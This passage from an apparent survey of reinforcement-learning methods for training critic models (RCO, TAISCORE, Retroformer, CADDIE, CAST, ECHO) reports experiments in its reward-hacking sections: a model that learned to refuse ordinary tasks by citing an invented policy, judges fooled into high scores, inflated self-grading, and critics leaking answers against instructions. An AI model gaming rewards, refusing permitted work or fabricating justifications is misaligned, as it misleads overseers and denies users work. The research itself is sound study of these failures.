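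Xi and colleagues tried a simple version in an appendix to Critique-RL. The solver, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, summarized news articles, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the summaries. The critic's usefulness reward was the revised summary's score. The critic also rated the first summary from 1 to 10, and its verdict reward depended on how closely that rating matched the reward model's. First summaries scored 19.69 on average, while revised summaries scored 19.94 with an untrained critic and 20.81 with the trained one. The critic's average rating error fell from 2.77 points to 0.98.

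The same reward model supplied both the training rewards and the final scores. The critic clearly learned to predict and raise that model's scores, but Xi and colleagues didn't test whether readers would prefer the summaries. Evaluations of other critics have a similar weakness. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic trained by imitation, without a usefulness reward, and reports that 73.17% of its revised answers were improvements. GPT-5 both wrote the examples that the critic imitated and judged the revisions.

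### RCO: counting the revisions that a judge prefers

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, used one judge for training and another for testing. In their method, RCO (Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization), the critic writes four critiques of each first attempt, and the solver writes five revisions for each critique. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then compares every revision with the first attempt twice, with the order swapped, because judge models can favor an answer for its position. A revision earns 1 if the judge prefers it, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the judge prefers the first attempt.

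The critique's score is the average of its ten judgments. If four revisions win in both orders and the fifth wins in only one, the score is 0.9. The score measures how often the revisions win, not by how much, so a critique that reliably produces a tiny improvement scores as well as one that reliably produces a large one.

The critic writes all its critiques before training starts, and training then adjusts how probable each one is. The aim is to maximize the average score minus β × (drift from the original critic). The best solution has a known form:

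new probability of c = original probability of c × exp(score of c ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the average of exp(score ÷ β) over the original critic's critiques, which RCO estimates from the four it has. Taking logarithms gives a target for each critique, and training minimizes the squared difference between

log(new probability ÷ original probability) and (score ÷ β) − log Z

Suppose the four critiques score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. With β = 1, training aims to make them 1.38, 1.02, 0.92 and 0.68 times as probable as before. With β = 0.1, it aims to make the first 3.7 times as probable and the other three much rarer. If all four scores are equal, the target is no change.

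The training prompts covered dialog, summarization, question answering, mathematics and code. Four Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters wrote 8,000 first attempts. Yu and colleagues trained five critics with 7 to 13 billion parameters on these attempts. Each critic required 160,000 revisions and 320,000 judgments.

In the main baseline, the same Qwen judge reads two critiques of an attempt and chooses the better one without using revisions. The critic learns from these choices by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen critique more probable relative to the rejected one. For the test, GPT-4 compared revisions with first attempts on 2,500 prompts from other datasets. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the revision, with ties counted as half.

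| Critic | Untrained | Trained on ranked critiques | RCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 70.8 | 72.3 | 81.1 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 |
| Auto-J-13B | 69.7 | 74.2 | 78.8 |
| UltraCM-13B | 63.6 | 73.8 | 78.8 |

When the solvers revised without any critique, GPT-4 preferred the revision 72.6% of the time. Critics trained by ranking critiques directly were therefore hardly better than no critic, while RCO's critics clearly helped. An untrained LLaMA-3-70B critic scored 82.2, higher than four of the five RCO critics.

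Besides the reward, the two methods differ in their training objectives and amount of data. RCO had 40 judgments for each first attempt, while the baseline had only two ranked pairs. When Yu and colleagues reduced RCO to two critiques with one revision each, it still beat the baseline, so the extra data can't fully explain RCO's advantage. The different training objective might still explain part of it.

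Some of the test questions did have answer keys, so the judge's influence can be checked. With LLaMA-3-8B as the critic, the solvers' accuracy on GSM8K rose from 42.1% on first attempts to 71.0% after RCO's critiques, compared with 54.4% when they revised without a critique and 60.8% with the critic trained on ranked critiques. On MATH, the RCO critic raised accuracy from 17.1% to 32.3%, and the ranked-critique critic raised it to 21.9%. A judge's preferences were evidently a good enough reward to improve accuracy in mathematics. The math results are weaker evidence for dialog and summaries, where a judge can't work out the right answer, although human raters also preferred RCO's revisions overall.

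RCO didn't depend much on the choice of judge either. Yu and colleagues tried GPT-4o, smaller judge and reward models, and the critic itself in place of Qwen. Every replacement except PairRM, the least accurate judge, produced a critic that scored between 82 and 84. But the critic never wrote new critiques during training, so it had little chance to discover a judge's weaknesses.

### TAISCORE: did the critique cause the improvement?

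RCO does not show the critique to its judge, so a critique can score highly even if the solver ignores it and improves the essay in some other way. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, by Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, proposes TAISCORE (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score), a reward meant to exclude such cases.

The judge, gpt-oss-120b, sees the task, the first attempt, the critique and the revision. It gives four ratings from 1 to 10:

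- whether the critique identifies a real and important weakness
- whether the revision follows the critique
- whether the revision improves the aspect that the critique was about
- whether the critique and revision stay faithful to the task

The judge then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, and only this score becomes the reward. No formula connects it to the four ratings. The prompt includes an instruction to give low scores when the revision "improves for reasons unrelated to the critique."

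One of their examples shows why the second rating matters. Qwen3-8B had written a martial-arts story that was supposed to center on calligraphy. Qwen3-32B's critique recommended coordinated changes to the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. Qwen3-8B's critique mainly recommended adding a former rival, clarifying the link between calligraphy and freedom, and showing the journey's effect on others in the ending. A judge that saw only the story and the critiques rated the larger model's critique higher, at 9.00 against 8.33, but the solver followed it far less, at 3.50 against 8.75. Kim and colleagues picked this case to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

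GRPO compares critiques of the same attempt, so rewarding only the outcome is noisy but not biased toward useless critiques. This weakens the case for checking whether a critique caused the improvement. TAISCORE may reduce the noise, but only if the judge can tell what caused an improvement.

### Small differences between rewards

The critic and the solver both started as Qwen3-8B. Kim and colleagues trained critics with three rewards, using groups of four critiques and one revision per critique. The outcome-only reward came from a judge that saw the two versions but not the critique. The critique-quality reward came from a judge that saw the critique but not the revision.

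They then trained the solver by DPO on 6,000 pairs, each with a first attempt and a revision that gpt-oss-120b preferred to it. The table's last column gives the trained solver's score on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, when it answered in one attempt without a critique. The middle column gives the score of revisions made with each critic's help before the solver was trained.

| Critic | Immediate revision | Solver after training |
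|---|---|---|
| None (starting solver) | 72.33 | 72.33 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120b | 73.82 | 75.41 |
| Outcome-only reward | 74.44 | 75.63 |
| Critique-quality reward | 74.23 | 75.18 |
| TAISCORE | 75.11 | 75.96 |

An 8-billion-parameter critic trained with TAISCORE beat an untrained critic fifteen times its size. But the solver gained only 0.33 points more with TAISCORE than with the outcome-only reward (3.63 versus 3.30). The reported standard deviations are around 0.1, but they come from sampling one trained solver three times, so they don't show how much the score would vary across training runs.

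TAISCORE also came out ahead of these alternatives on the other five measures, which covered further writing tasks and research reports. Its largest lead over the outcome-only reward was 8.6 points, on a test of creative text generation, though it led the untrained 120B critic by only 2.9 there. On a test of open-ended questions, the differences were smaller than the standard deviations. (Kim and colleagues also updated the critic and solver in alternation, which raised the WritingBench score to 76.72.)

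The selection of training pairs probably narrowed the gaps, because gpt-oss-120b kept only the revisions it preferred and the solver never trained on the weaker critics' failures. No solver was trained on revisions made without a critique, so it's also unclear how much of the 3.63 points came from second attempts and selection alone.

The outcome-only reward was also at a disadvantage because it could take only the values 1, 0.5 and 0. If 80% of revisions beat the first attempt and the rest lose, all four critiques in a group will get the same reward 41% of the time, and those groups will provide no training signal. TAISCORE's ten-point scale allows finer distinctions. Using ten judgments per critique, as in RCO, would have made the outcome-only reward more competitive.

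### Was it the content of the critique?

The controls on immediate revision are more convincing. The same solver revised the same first attempts under four conditions:

| Critique | Gain on WritingBench |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| Generic advice | +1.01 |
| TAISCORE critique of another example | +0.55 |
| TAISCORE critique of this example | +2.78 |

About a third of the gain came from having a second attempt. Generic advice added almost nothing to that, and a critique meant for another example was worse than none. The critic's gain therefore can't have come mainly from a blanket trick, such as always asking for more detail, because that trick would still have worked when critiques were swapped between examples. The untrained 120B critic's gain of 1.49 also looks less impressive, since it is only about half a point more than the solver gained from a second attempt without a critique.

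The WritingBench scores still come from an automatic evaluator. To check the reward judge, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 revisions, four for each of 200 prompts. The two judges' top choices overlapped for 89.5% of the prompts, but ties make overlap more likely. If each judge had two tied favorites out of four, random choices would overlap 83% of the time. In pairs where neither judge gave a tie, they preferred the same revision 77.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

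That is decent agreement, but an untrained critic wrote all the critiques. A critic trained on gpt-oss-120b's scores might learn to write critiques that gpt-oss-120b overrates and Claude doesn't, and this check couldn't detect that because it was done before training.

Three university students also compared answers to 50 WritingBench prompts without knowing which system had written them. By majority vote, they preferred the TAISCORE-trained solver to the starting solver by 42 to 3, with 5 ties, and to the solver trained with the 120B critic by 35 to 7, with 7 ties. The second preference is much clearer than one would expect from a benchmark gap of 0.55. But the students didn't judge the solvers trained with the outcome-only or critique-quality rewards, so there is no evidence from human readers that TAISCORE's extra checks improve the writing.

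### Learning to please the judge

Judge scores can diverge from human opinion even without training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 critique, score and rewrite college application essays over five rounds. The model's scores rose well above those of human annotators, whose scores fell in the last round. The annotators saw continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation.

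A copy of GPT-3.5 given each essay alone scored it about as the humans did, so seeing the history of drafts and feedback seems to have caused much of the inflation. GPT-4 also inflated scores, but less. TAISCORE's judge also sees the earlier draft and the critique, so it might overestimate improvement, though newer models may be less prone to this.

A more recent result involves the same judge model as TAISCORE. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and scores, then used it to reward Llama-3.1-8B for following ordinary instructions. After 1,100 training steps, Llama had stopped doing the tasks. When asked for an essay on personal habits, it generated a refusal citing a platform policy against writing one, followed by an end-of-response marker, praise for the refusal and an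 invented policy to justify it.

gpt-oss-120b gave these outputs high scores, even after Liu and colleagues rewrote its prompt to target the trick. GPT-4.1 was also fooled. On a creative writing benchmark, it preferred Llama's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. In related runs with judges that didn't reason before scoring, larger judges only delayed the gaming, and giving a judge detailed scoring criteria didn't prevent it.

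Llama reached this point only after more than a million training outputs, whereas one pass through TAISCORE's 6,000 prompts produces 24,000 critiques. So although the TAISCORE experiments showed no obvious gaming, they are weak evidence that the reward would resist it in longer training.

The same judge, gpt-oss-120b, did better in another experiment. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, with a judge model checking each answer against a list of criteria. Three frontier models then reviewed the criteria that the judge had newly credited. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of new credits in medicine that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

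But even with the stronger judge, models that evaluated the answers without the list preferred the ones the model gave before training. After training, its answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. Checking answers accurately against a list doesn't help with qualities the list leaves out. TAISCORE could have a similar problem, since a revision can improve the targeted aspect and damage others, although its judge is prompted to penalize revisions that become worse or too long.

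Requiring several judges to agree gives only limited protection against rewarding wrong answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), Qwen3-4B answered grade-school math problems, judged its own answers without a reference, and trained on those judgments. Zhou kept its accuracy low by making it answer without writing out its reasoning. The share of its answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. Even when all three families had to approve an answer, 55% of the wrong ones passed.

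In these three training experiments, the model in training wrote the text that the judge scored. A critic rewarded only on the outcome doesn't write that text, so it can exploit the judge only by getting the solver to write something the judge overrates. Under TAISCORE, the critic can also influence the judge directly, because the judge reads the critique too. The critic might learn to flatter the judge, or to request small changes that the solver is sure to make. The judge is supposed to check that the weakness it raises is important, but the critic can learn to influence that rating as well.

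### Making the judge harder to exploit

A model can only be rewarded for a trick that it already produces sometimes. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) uses this to predict which trick a model will exploit first, by multiplying how often the model produces each trick before training by how often the judge accepts it. In the 12 runs where the model exploited the judge, the trick with the highest product was always exploited first. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first trick in only six of them.

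The tricks were crude, such as answering a math problem with a lone opening brace, and so rare that Lyu and colleagues had to plant them in the 1.5-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data. Still, a similar test should be possible for critics. For example, before training, researchers could count how often a critic praises its own advice and measure how much that praise raises the judge's score.

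They could also keep checking during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a test in which a stronger judge from another model family rescores the outputs every 20 steps. If the training judge's scores rise and the second judge's don't, the model is probably exploiting the training judge's errors. This test would have filled the gap in TAISCORE's check with Claude, though it would miss errors that both judges share.

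Zhou's most effective remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the answer it had to assess. This cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. The method works for arithmetic because correct answers match, whereas good essays on the same subject can have almost nothing in common. For writing, *R2-Write* (2026) uses a weaker safeguard, rewarding a model's reflections on its own draft only if a judge rates the finished text at least as good as a reference. Plausible criticism therefore gets no reward when the text is poor, but the method still relies on a judge to identify poor texts.

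Another option is to use human ratings. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) trained three small models on human ratings of 1,920 pieces of feedback, then used their predictions as the reward. The predictions correlated with human ratings at 0.87 for whether feedback was specific to the story, 0.65 for whether following it would improve the story, and 0.54 for whether it addressed the biggest problem. This method doesn't require revising the stories, but it also doesn't test whether the advice works when followed.

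*RbtAct* (2026) takes its signal from researchers' replies to peer reviews of their own work, using them to identify comments that led to a change or a commitment to make one. These researchers have a real reason to act on good advice, but a promise to revise a paper doesn't guarantee that the paper improved.

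## How are critics trained to advise agents on tasks of many steps?

In the setups described so far, the solver writes a complete answer and then revises it. An agent instead takes an action, such as a web search or a command, reads the result, and uses it to choose the next action. A run can take dozens of steps, and often it's only clear at the end whether it succeeded.

Tasks of many steps make the critic's job harder, because any earlier action may have caused a failure. They also make training harder, because a comment may have had little to do with a success thirty steps later. Working out which action or comment deserves the credit is called credit assignment. The critic can comment on a failed run before the agent starts again, or interrupt a run while there is still time to change it.

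### Comments on a failed run

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had agents learn from failed runs without any training. After each failure, a language model wrote a short reflection on what went wrong, and the agent read its latest reflections before trying again. They tested this on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, such as heating a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. Their GPT-3 agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over twelve trials.

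But an untrained model can write useless reflections. In one ALFWorld example, the agent's task was to heat a mug, and the reflection from its first trial proposed finding a different task, such as looking for a book to read. That example comes from Yao, Heinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Retroformer*, who kept Reflexion's loop and trained the model that writes the reflections. Their critic was LongChat, a model with 7 billion parameters, and the agent was a frozen GPT-3 or GPT-4. The reward for a reflection was

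return of the next run − return of the failed run

where the return is the total reward for a run. In ALFWorld it is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The other two environments give partial credit. HotPotQA has questions that take several Wikipedia searches to answer, and WebShop asks the agent to buy a product that fits a description.

Yao and colleagues set the agent to always choose its most probable output, so that differences between runs would come mostly from the reflections. They collected 3,383 reflections for HotPotQA, of which 1,084 had a positive reward, but only 523 for ALFWorld and 267 for WebShop. They first trained the critic to imitate the reflections with positive rewards. They then trained a reward model to predict which of two reflections on the same failed run would lead to the better retry, and used its predictions as the reward for PPO. Because both reflections follow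 the same run, that run's return cancels out of the comparison, just as the first attempt's score canceled out with Critique-RL's change reward.

The table shows success rates for the GPT-3 agent.

| | HotPotQA | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, no reflection | 34% | 62.7% | 33% |
| Reflexion, one retry | 42% | 76.9% | 35% |
| Retroformer, one retry | 48% | 97.8% | 34% |
| Reflexion, four retries | 50% | 84.3% | 35% |
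| Retroformer, four retries | 54% | 100% | 36% |

Training made a large difference only in ALFWorld, where one retry with a trained reflection did about as well as Shinn and colleagues' twelve trials. HotPotQA and WebShop had 100 test tasks each, and after four retries Retroformer was ahead by four tasks on HotPotQA and one on WebShop.

The agent retried only after a failure, so these scores could never fall. On HotPotQA, detecting a failure also required the answer key. But extra attempts alone probably don't explain the gains on HotPotQA, because Shinn and colleagues found that without reflections, their agents never solved a question they had failed the first time.

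A reflection can earn this reward without correctly diagnosing the agent's error. In one HotPotQA example, the question asked for a *Teen Titans* spinoff series, and the agent answered with both the spinoff and the original show. The untrained critic told the agent to repeat much the same searches. The trained critic wrote a more focused reflection, but it misdiagnosed the error as a failure to find the spinoff, which the agent had found.

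### What is one comment worth?

Retroformer compares whole runs, so everything that happens in the second run affects the reflection's score. A more precise method is to save a run at step k and let the agent finish it several times, with and without a comment. Then

value of a comment at step k = success rate with the comment − success rate without it

In an invented example, an agent has to name the river that flows through a novelist's birthplace. After four searches it has identified the novelist but keeps reading about the novel. The agent then finishes the run from this point ten times with no comment from the critic, and ten times with each of three different comments.

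| Comment after step 4 | Successes in 10 | Value | Difference from the average comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | – | – |
| "You have the author. Search for her birthplace." | 7 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| "Keep searching carefully." | 3 | 0 | −0.1 |
| "Check when the novel came out." | 2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

All these continuations share their first four steps, so differences between comments can't come from luck in those steps, though they can still come from luck in later ones. The best comment's value of +0.4 has a standard error of about 0.2, so ten continuations are barely enough to distinguish its effect from that of no comment. They are far too few to show that the last comment does any harm.

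The method also gives the critic no credit for noticing a mistake that can no longer be fixed. If the agent has already refunded the wrong purchase and can't reverse the refund, every continuation will fail, whatever the critic says.

### CADDIE: sixteen comments on the same moment

Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, turned this kind of branching into a training method called CADDIE. It works as follows:

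1. A frozen agent starts a task and stops at a random step. For search tasks, this is somewhere between steps 1 and 10.
2. The critic reads the run so far and writes 16 critiques, each with a short analysis followed by advice.
3. The agent finishes the run once after each critique.
4. A critique earns 1 if its run succeeds and 0 if it fails. A critique in the wrong format earns −1 without a run.

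CADDIE then calculates advantages as in GRPO and discards groups with identical results, as DAPO does, so it doesn't train on moments when a comment makes no difference.

The main version never runs the agent without a comment, so its baseline is the group's average rather than the success rate with no comment. The two baselines can treat the same comment differently. In the example above, "Keep searching carefully" leaves the success rate unchanged, which would earn it neither reward nor penalty against the no-comment baseline, but a group baseline discourages it because it does worse than the average comment.

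Polezhaev and colleagues also tried using the agent's success rate without a comment as the baseline. The critic improved quickly at first but later fell behind the main version, though they tested this on only 20 tasks, with no measure of uncertainty. They suggest that once most comments are better than none, even the weaker ones get a positive advantage. If the agent succeeded 9, 8 and 7 times out of ten with the three comments in the example, each would beat the rate without a comment by at least 0.4, and training would reinforce all three. With the group's average of 0.8 as the baseline, training would discourage the weakest.

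Running the agent five times per critique gave smoother progress but a similar final result, so the researchers kept to one run. That is fewer than RefCritic's eight revisions per critique, but each run may involve many actions. The environment also has to return to the same state 16 times. For searches in a fixed collection of documents, replaying the earlier steps is often enough. For software tasks, researchers may have to save and restore both files and running programs, and some outside services can't be reset at all.

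CADDIE has no supervised stage and no verdict reward. The critic starts as an ordinary Qwen3-4B model that has not been trained on example critiques. CTRL and Critique-RL both used a warm start. Perhaps CADDIE can do without one because even a mediocre comment mid-run leaves the agent some chance of success, so many groups contain both successes and failures.

### How much CADDIE helped the agent it was trained with

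The agent was also Qwen3-4B. One critic trained on three of ALFWorld's six task types and was tested on all six. Two others trained on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining two to four facts. In the "attached" setting, the agent searches 20 passages supplied with the question, and in the "wiki" setting it searches Wikipedia. During tests, the agent could ask for up to three critiques per run. The figures are average success rates over eight runs per task.

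| Critic | MuSiQue, attached | MuSiQue, wiki | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 10.4% | 23.8% |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 23.3% | 16.1% | 20.2% |
| Untrained Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| CADDIE | 46.9% | 21.1% | 49.7% |

The untrained Qwen3-4B critic is the best comparison because it is the same model before training, and the agent could consult it in the same way. Training added 23.6 points on MuSiQue with attached passages and 29.5 on ALFWorld, but only 5.1 on Wikipedia searches. On those searches, the agent's score with the trained critic was within the margin of error of its score with Kimi K3, a much stronger model used as a critic without training.

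These are large gains from a low baseline. In Retroformer's tests, GPT-3 completed 62.7% of 134 ALFWorld tasks in one run with no critic, though it had example runs in its prompt. CADDIE's agent was therefore weak, and some of its mistakes may have been easy to correct. CADDIE also did not test generic advice or critiques from other runs, so part of the gain could come from advice that would suit almost any run, such as to keep searching or to stop and answer.

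The critic is less able to leak answers on these tasks because it often can't solve them from what it has read. It doesn't know what the next search will return. Polezhaev and colleagues also tried the method on mathematics, where the critic has all the information it needs. After a few hundred training steps, the critic increasingly wrote out solutions for the agent to follow, as the earlier arithmetic on leakage would predict.

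The critic can also leak the answer when the agent has to search for it, because once the agent has found the evidence, the critic can read the answer there too. In one web research task, the agent had to find the title of a paper, and the critic told it to return the final answer and quoted the title in full. The critic was then doing part of the agent's job, although it had been instructed not to complete the task. The advice was still useful, because with an untrained critic the agent kept checking details until it ran out of budget.

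If researchers can change the agent's weights, they may not need a critic. Direct reinforcement learning on MuSiQue raised the same agent to 49.7% with attached passages, slightly above the 46.9% it reached with CADDIE. Polezhaev and colleagues then froze this improved agent and trained a new critic for it, which raised success to 63.6%. The original critic, trained with the agent's earlier version, raised it only to 51.7%. A critic can evidently become outdated when its agent improves, which is one reason to train the two together, as a system called ECHO does. With Wikipedia searches, though, the original critic did slightly better than the new one, which had trained only on attached passages. (The original critics also helped some other agent models, to varying degrees.)

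### When should the critic speak?

A comment's usefulness depends heavily on its timing. In further tests on MuSiQue with attached passages, the Qwen3-4B agent received one critique at a fixed step:

| Step | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22.1% |
| 3 | 17.8% |
| 4 | 30.9% |
| 5 | 33.7% |

Giving the critique after step 4 instead of step 3 raised the success rate by 13 points. A critique after step 3 may have done harm, since the agent had reached 21.6% with no critic in the main test. Polezhaev and colleagues could explain some timing effects by looking at individual runs. In an airline booking task, for example, advice at step 2 stopped the agent from pursuing the wrong record, but by step 3 the agent had already committed to it. They found other differences harder to explain.

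Asking for advice at a fixed step may work well for one task or agent but badly for another, so in the main tests the agent chose when to ask. However, a frozen agent has had no training in asking for help. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, gave their agents a similar tool and found that frontier models almost never used it. CADDIE's prompts push the agent quite hard to ask. The MuSiQue prompt, for example, calls the critic "a very important tool" and recommends using it at least once. The agent's requests therefore partly reflect the prompt, and don't necessarily show that it can tell when it is stuck.

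### Other ways to train an agent's critic

Asawa and colleagues trained Advisor Models, small open models that advise a frozen commercial model. Like CADDIE, their method rewards the critic for the outcome of the task. Three other methods rely mainly on a stronger model for examples of good criticism. *The Lighthouse of Language* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents critique-guided improvement (CGI), which trains a critic and then an agent that uses it. *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to check an agent's tool calls, such as a request to issue a refund, before they take effect. *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains critics for coding agents.

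| Method | When the critic speaks | What trains the critic | Is the agent trained too? | Is the critic present in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retroformer | After a failed run | Change in return | No | Yes |
| CADDIE | During a run | Outcome of the rest of the run | No | Yes, on request |
| Advisor Models | Before or after an attempt, or every 5 steps | Outcome of the task | No | Yes |
| CGI | Before every action | GPT-4's critiques from successful runs | Yes, afterwards | Yes |
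| CAST | Before a proposed action takes effect | Labels and explanations from teacher models | Yes, afterwards | Optional |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Every 5 or 10 steps | A teacher's critiques, then a judge's preferences | No | Yes |

Some of the advisors in **Advisor Models** give advice before the first attempt, so they aren't critics in the usual sense, but the one for a tax calculation task reads a first attempt. GPT-4.1 mini was right 64.8% of the time without an advisor, 52.0% with an untrained advisor and 76.8% with a trained one, on a test set of only 25 problems.

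The version for coding agents speaks every five steps. Its reward is 0 if the agent fails to fix the software issue, and otherwise

0.5 + 0.5 × (40 − steps taken) ÷ 40

A fix in 20 steps earns a reward of 0.75 and a fix in 10 earns 0.875, so faster fixes earn more, but even a slow fix earns more than a failure. On its own, Gemini 2.5 Flash resolved 61.2% of issues in an average of 19.1 steps. With an untrained advisor, it averaged 13.7 steps but resolved 52.6%. With the trained advisor, it again resolved 61.2%, in an average of 14.4 steps. The advisor was trained on 56 issues from one Python library, and the test issues came from the same library.

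In this set-up several pieces of advice share one reward, so a bad early comment gets credit if a later one makes up for it. CADDIE avoids this in training because its critic comments only once per run. Asawa and colleagues also considered averaging the reward over several attempts by the solver, but found it too expensive. As with CADDIE, training the solver directly worked better when they could do it. On a translation task scored by similarity to a reference translation, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 31.2 to 39.0 with a trained advisor and to 42.4 with direct reinforcement learning.

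In CGI, the agent, Llama-3-8B, proposes five possible actions at each step. The critic, also Llama-3-8B, grades each one and suggests changes, and the agent then decides what to do. To create the training data, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 write critiques, giving it an expert's run of the same task, and kept only the critiques from runs that succeeded. The critic learns only by imitating these critiques, and a bad comment stays in the data if the agent succeeded anyway.

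The table gives the average score on WebShop, TextCraft (making items in a text version of *Minecraft*) and ScienceWorld (simple science experiments).

| Critic | Original agent | Agent fine-tuned on expert runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 51.7 |
| The agent itself | 10.2 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 54.0 |
| Trained critic | 61.4 | 62.2 |

The small critic did much better than GPT-4o, but unlike GPT-4o, it had learned from critiques based on expert runs in the same environments. The ScienceWorld training tasks also came from that environment's test set, so some may have overlapped with the evaluation.

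Fine-tuning the agent on expert runs made it much better alone, but the critic then helped it far less. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents have to learn to use criticism. They trained the original agent for three rounds on its successful runs, including examples of critiques and the actions that followed. Its average with the critic rose to 74.2. Training on successful runs without critiques reached 58.2. In the first round, leaving out the examples of how to respond to critiques lowered the average from 68.5 to 50.4. The critic changed the agent's actions most often in the first fifth of a run, which fits the idea that early advice prevents wasted exploration.

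**CAST.** Reviewing an action before it happens is most useful when the action can't be undone. Saeidi and colleagues collected 2,500 runs of retail customer-service tasks and had a team of teacher models label each action as valid or invalid and explain why. The teachers had information the agent lacked, such as the correct sequence of actions. The critic learned to reproduce their labels and explanations using only what the agent knew at the time, much as CTRL's critic learned from critiques written using the test results.

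The main measure is how often an agent succeeds in all four of four runs at the same task. For a frozen Qwen3-32B agent, this averaged 11.5% over four customer-service domains without a critic and 19.5% with an 8-billion-parameter CAST critic. Success in a single run fell slightly, from 31.7% to 30.4%, so the critic seems to have made the agent more consistent without making it more capable.

Single-run success fell to 22.8% with GPT-4.1 as an untrained critic, apparently because of false alarms. GPT-4.1 flagged about 66% of correct actions as wrong, while the 8-billion-parameter CAST critic flagged about 15%. When every action needs approval, an agent can spend much of a run justifying or redoing correct actions.

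Saeidi and colleagues also used the critic to collect successful runs and fine-tuned smaller agents on them. These agents can work without the critic, and sometimes they did better that way. On retail tasks, the 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded in all four runs on 16.5% of tasks alone and 9.6% with its critic. On telecom tasks, the 8-billion-parameter agent did better with its critic, 27.8% against 11.1%, but that test had only 18 tasks.

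Gandhi and colleagues train a critic for coding agents, first by having it imitate critiques written by Claude Opus 4.6. Unlike CADDIE, they keep these critiques whether or not the run succeeded, arguing that success depends more on the agent than on the critic. After this stage, only 29% of the critic's comments were both correct and specific, compared with 67% of Claude Opus 4.6's. Another 53% of the critic's comments pointed in the right direction but were too vague.

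They therefore had the critic write ten comments at each point and used a judge model to choose the best and worst for DPO training. The critics have 4 or 8 billion parameters, and the 4-billion-parameter one went through both stages. In the best results, six frozen agents scored 5.6 to 16.0 points higher with a critic than without one on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software issues. The comments are designed to contain no code or commands, so the agents still had to write every fix.

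This approach avoids the noise in outcomes and needs no branching, but it can reward a comment only for looking right to the judge. CADDIE's reward depends on whether the comment works for a particular agent, and measuring that takes many more runs. The two studies used different agents and tasks, so their gains don't show which approach uses compute better.

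## What happens when the critic and the solver are trained together?

A critic trained with a frozen solver learns to fix that solver's mistakes. If the solver later improves, its mistakes change and some of the critic's advice becomes redundant. Co-training updates both models in the same process so that the critic can adapt to the solver's new mistakes.

In the earlier second-largest function example, a critic that has seen many duplicate bugs learns to write "sorting keeps duplicates". Once the solver adds `set` without being told, that comment is useless, and the remaining failures are different. For example, the corrected function crashes on [5, 5] because the list has only one distinct value. A critic that still looks for duplicate bugs will miss this crash or object to code that already handles duplicates.

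On MuSiQue's supplied passages, for instance, CADDIE's original critic helped the improved agent far less than a newly trained one did. In *MedicalRSI*, Wang, Palangi and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect on tasks with hospital records. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to write advice for itself from its failures. The advice was a reusable procedure or piece of code for one type of task, not a critique of one answer. After ten rounds of training, advice saved from the first round raised the solver's success rate by 3.9 points, and advice from the last round raised it by 20.1. In the same experiment with Gemma-4-E4B, the solver did worse with the first-round advice than with no advice.

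### When to update each model

One option is to alternate, first training the critic with the solver frozen, then the solver with the critic frozen. Each model has a fixed partner while it trains, so the gradient derived for CTRL still applies.

When the critic and the solver are updated simultaneously, both learn from the same attempts, critiques and revisions. This saves computation, but a critique's reward depends on a solver that changes after every update.

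One network can also serve as both critic and solver. This requires only one set of weights, and what the network learns in one role may help it in the other. Wang and colleagues found that a shared network solved 85.1% of tasks, compared with 80.0% when each role had its own adapter (a small set of added weights). *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes a version without a usefulness reward, in which the network alternates between periods of training to solve problems and training to judge the answers it has just produced. In *PAG* (2025), the network switches between solving and judging within a single conversation.

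### ECHO: updating both at once

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, present ECHO, which trains an agent and its critic simultaneously. Both start from the same model, either Qwen3-4B or Qwen2.5-7B. One training step works as follows:

1. The solver attempts a task once, and the attempt gets a score between 0 and 1.
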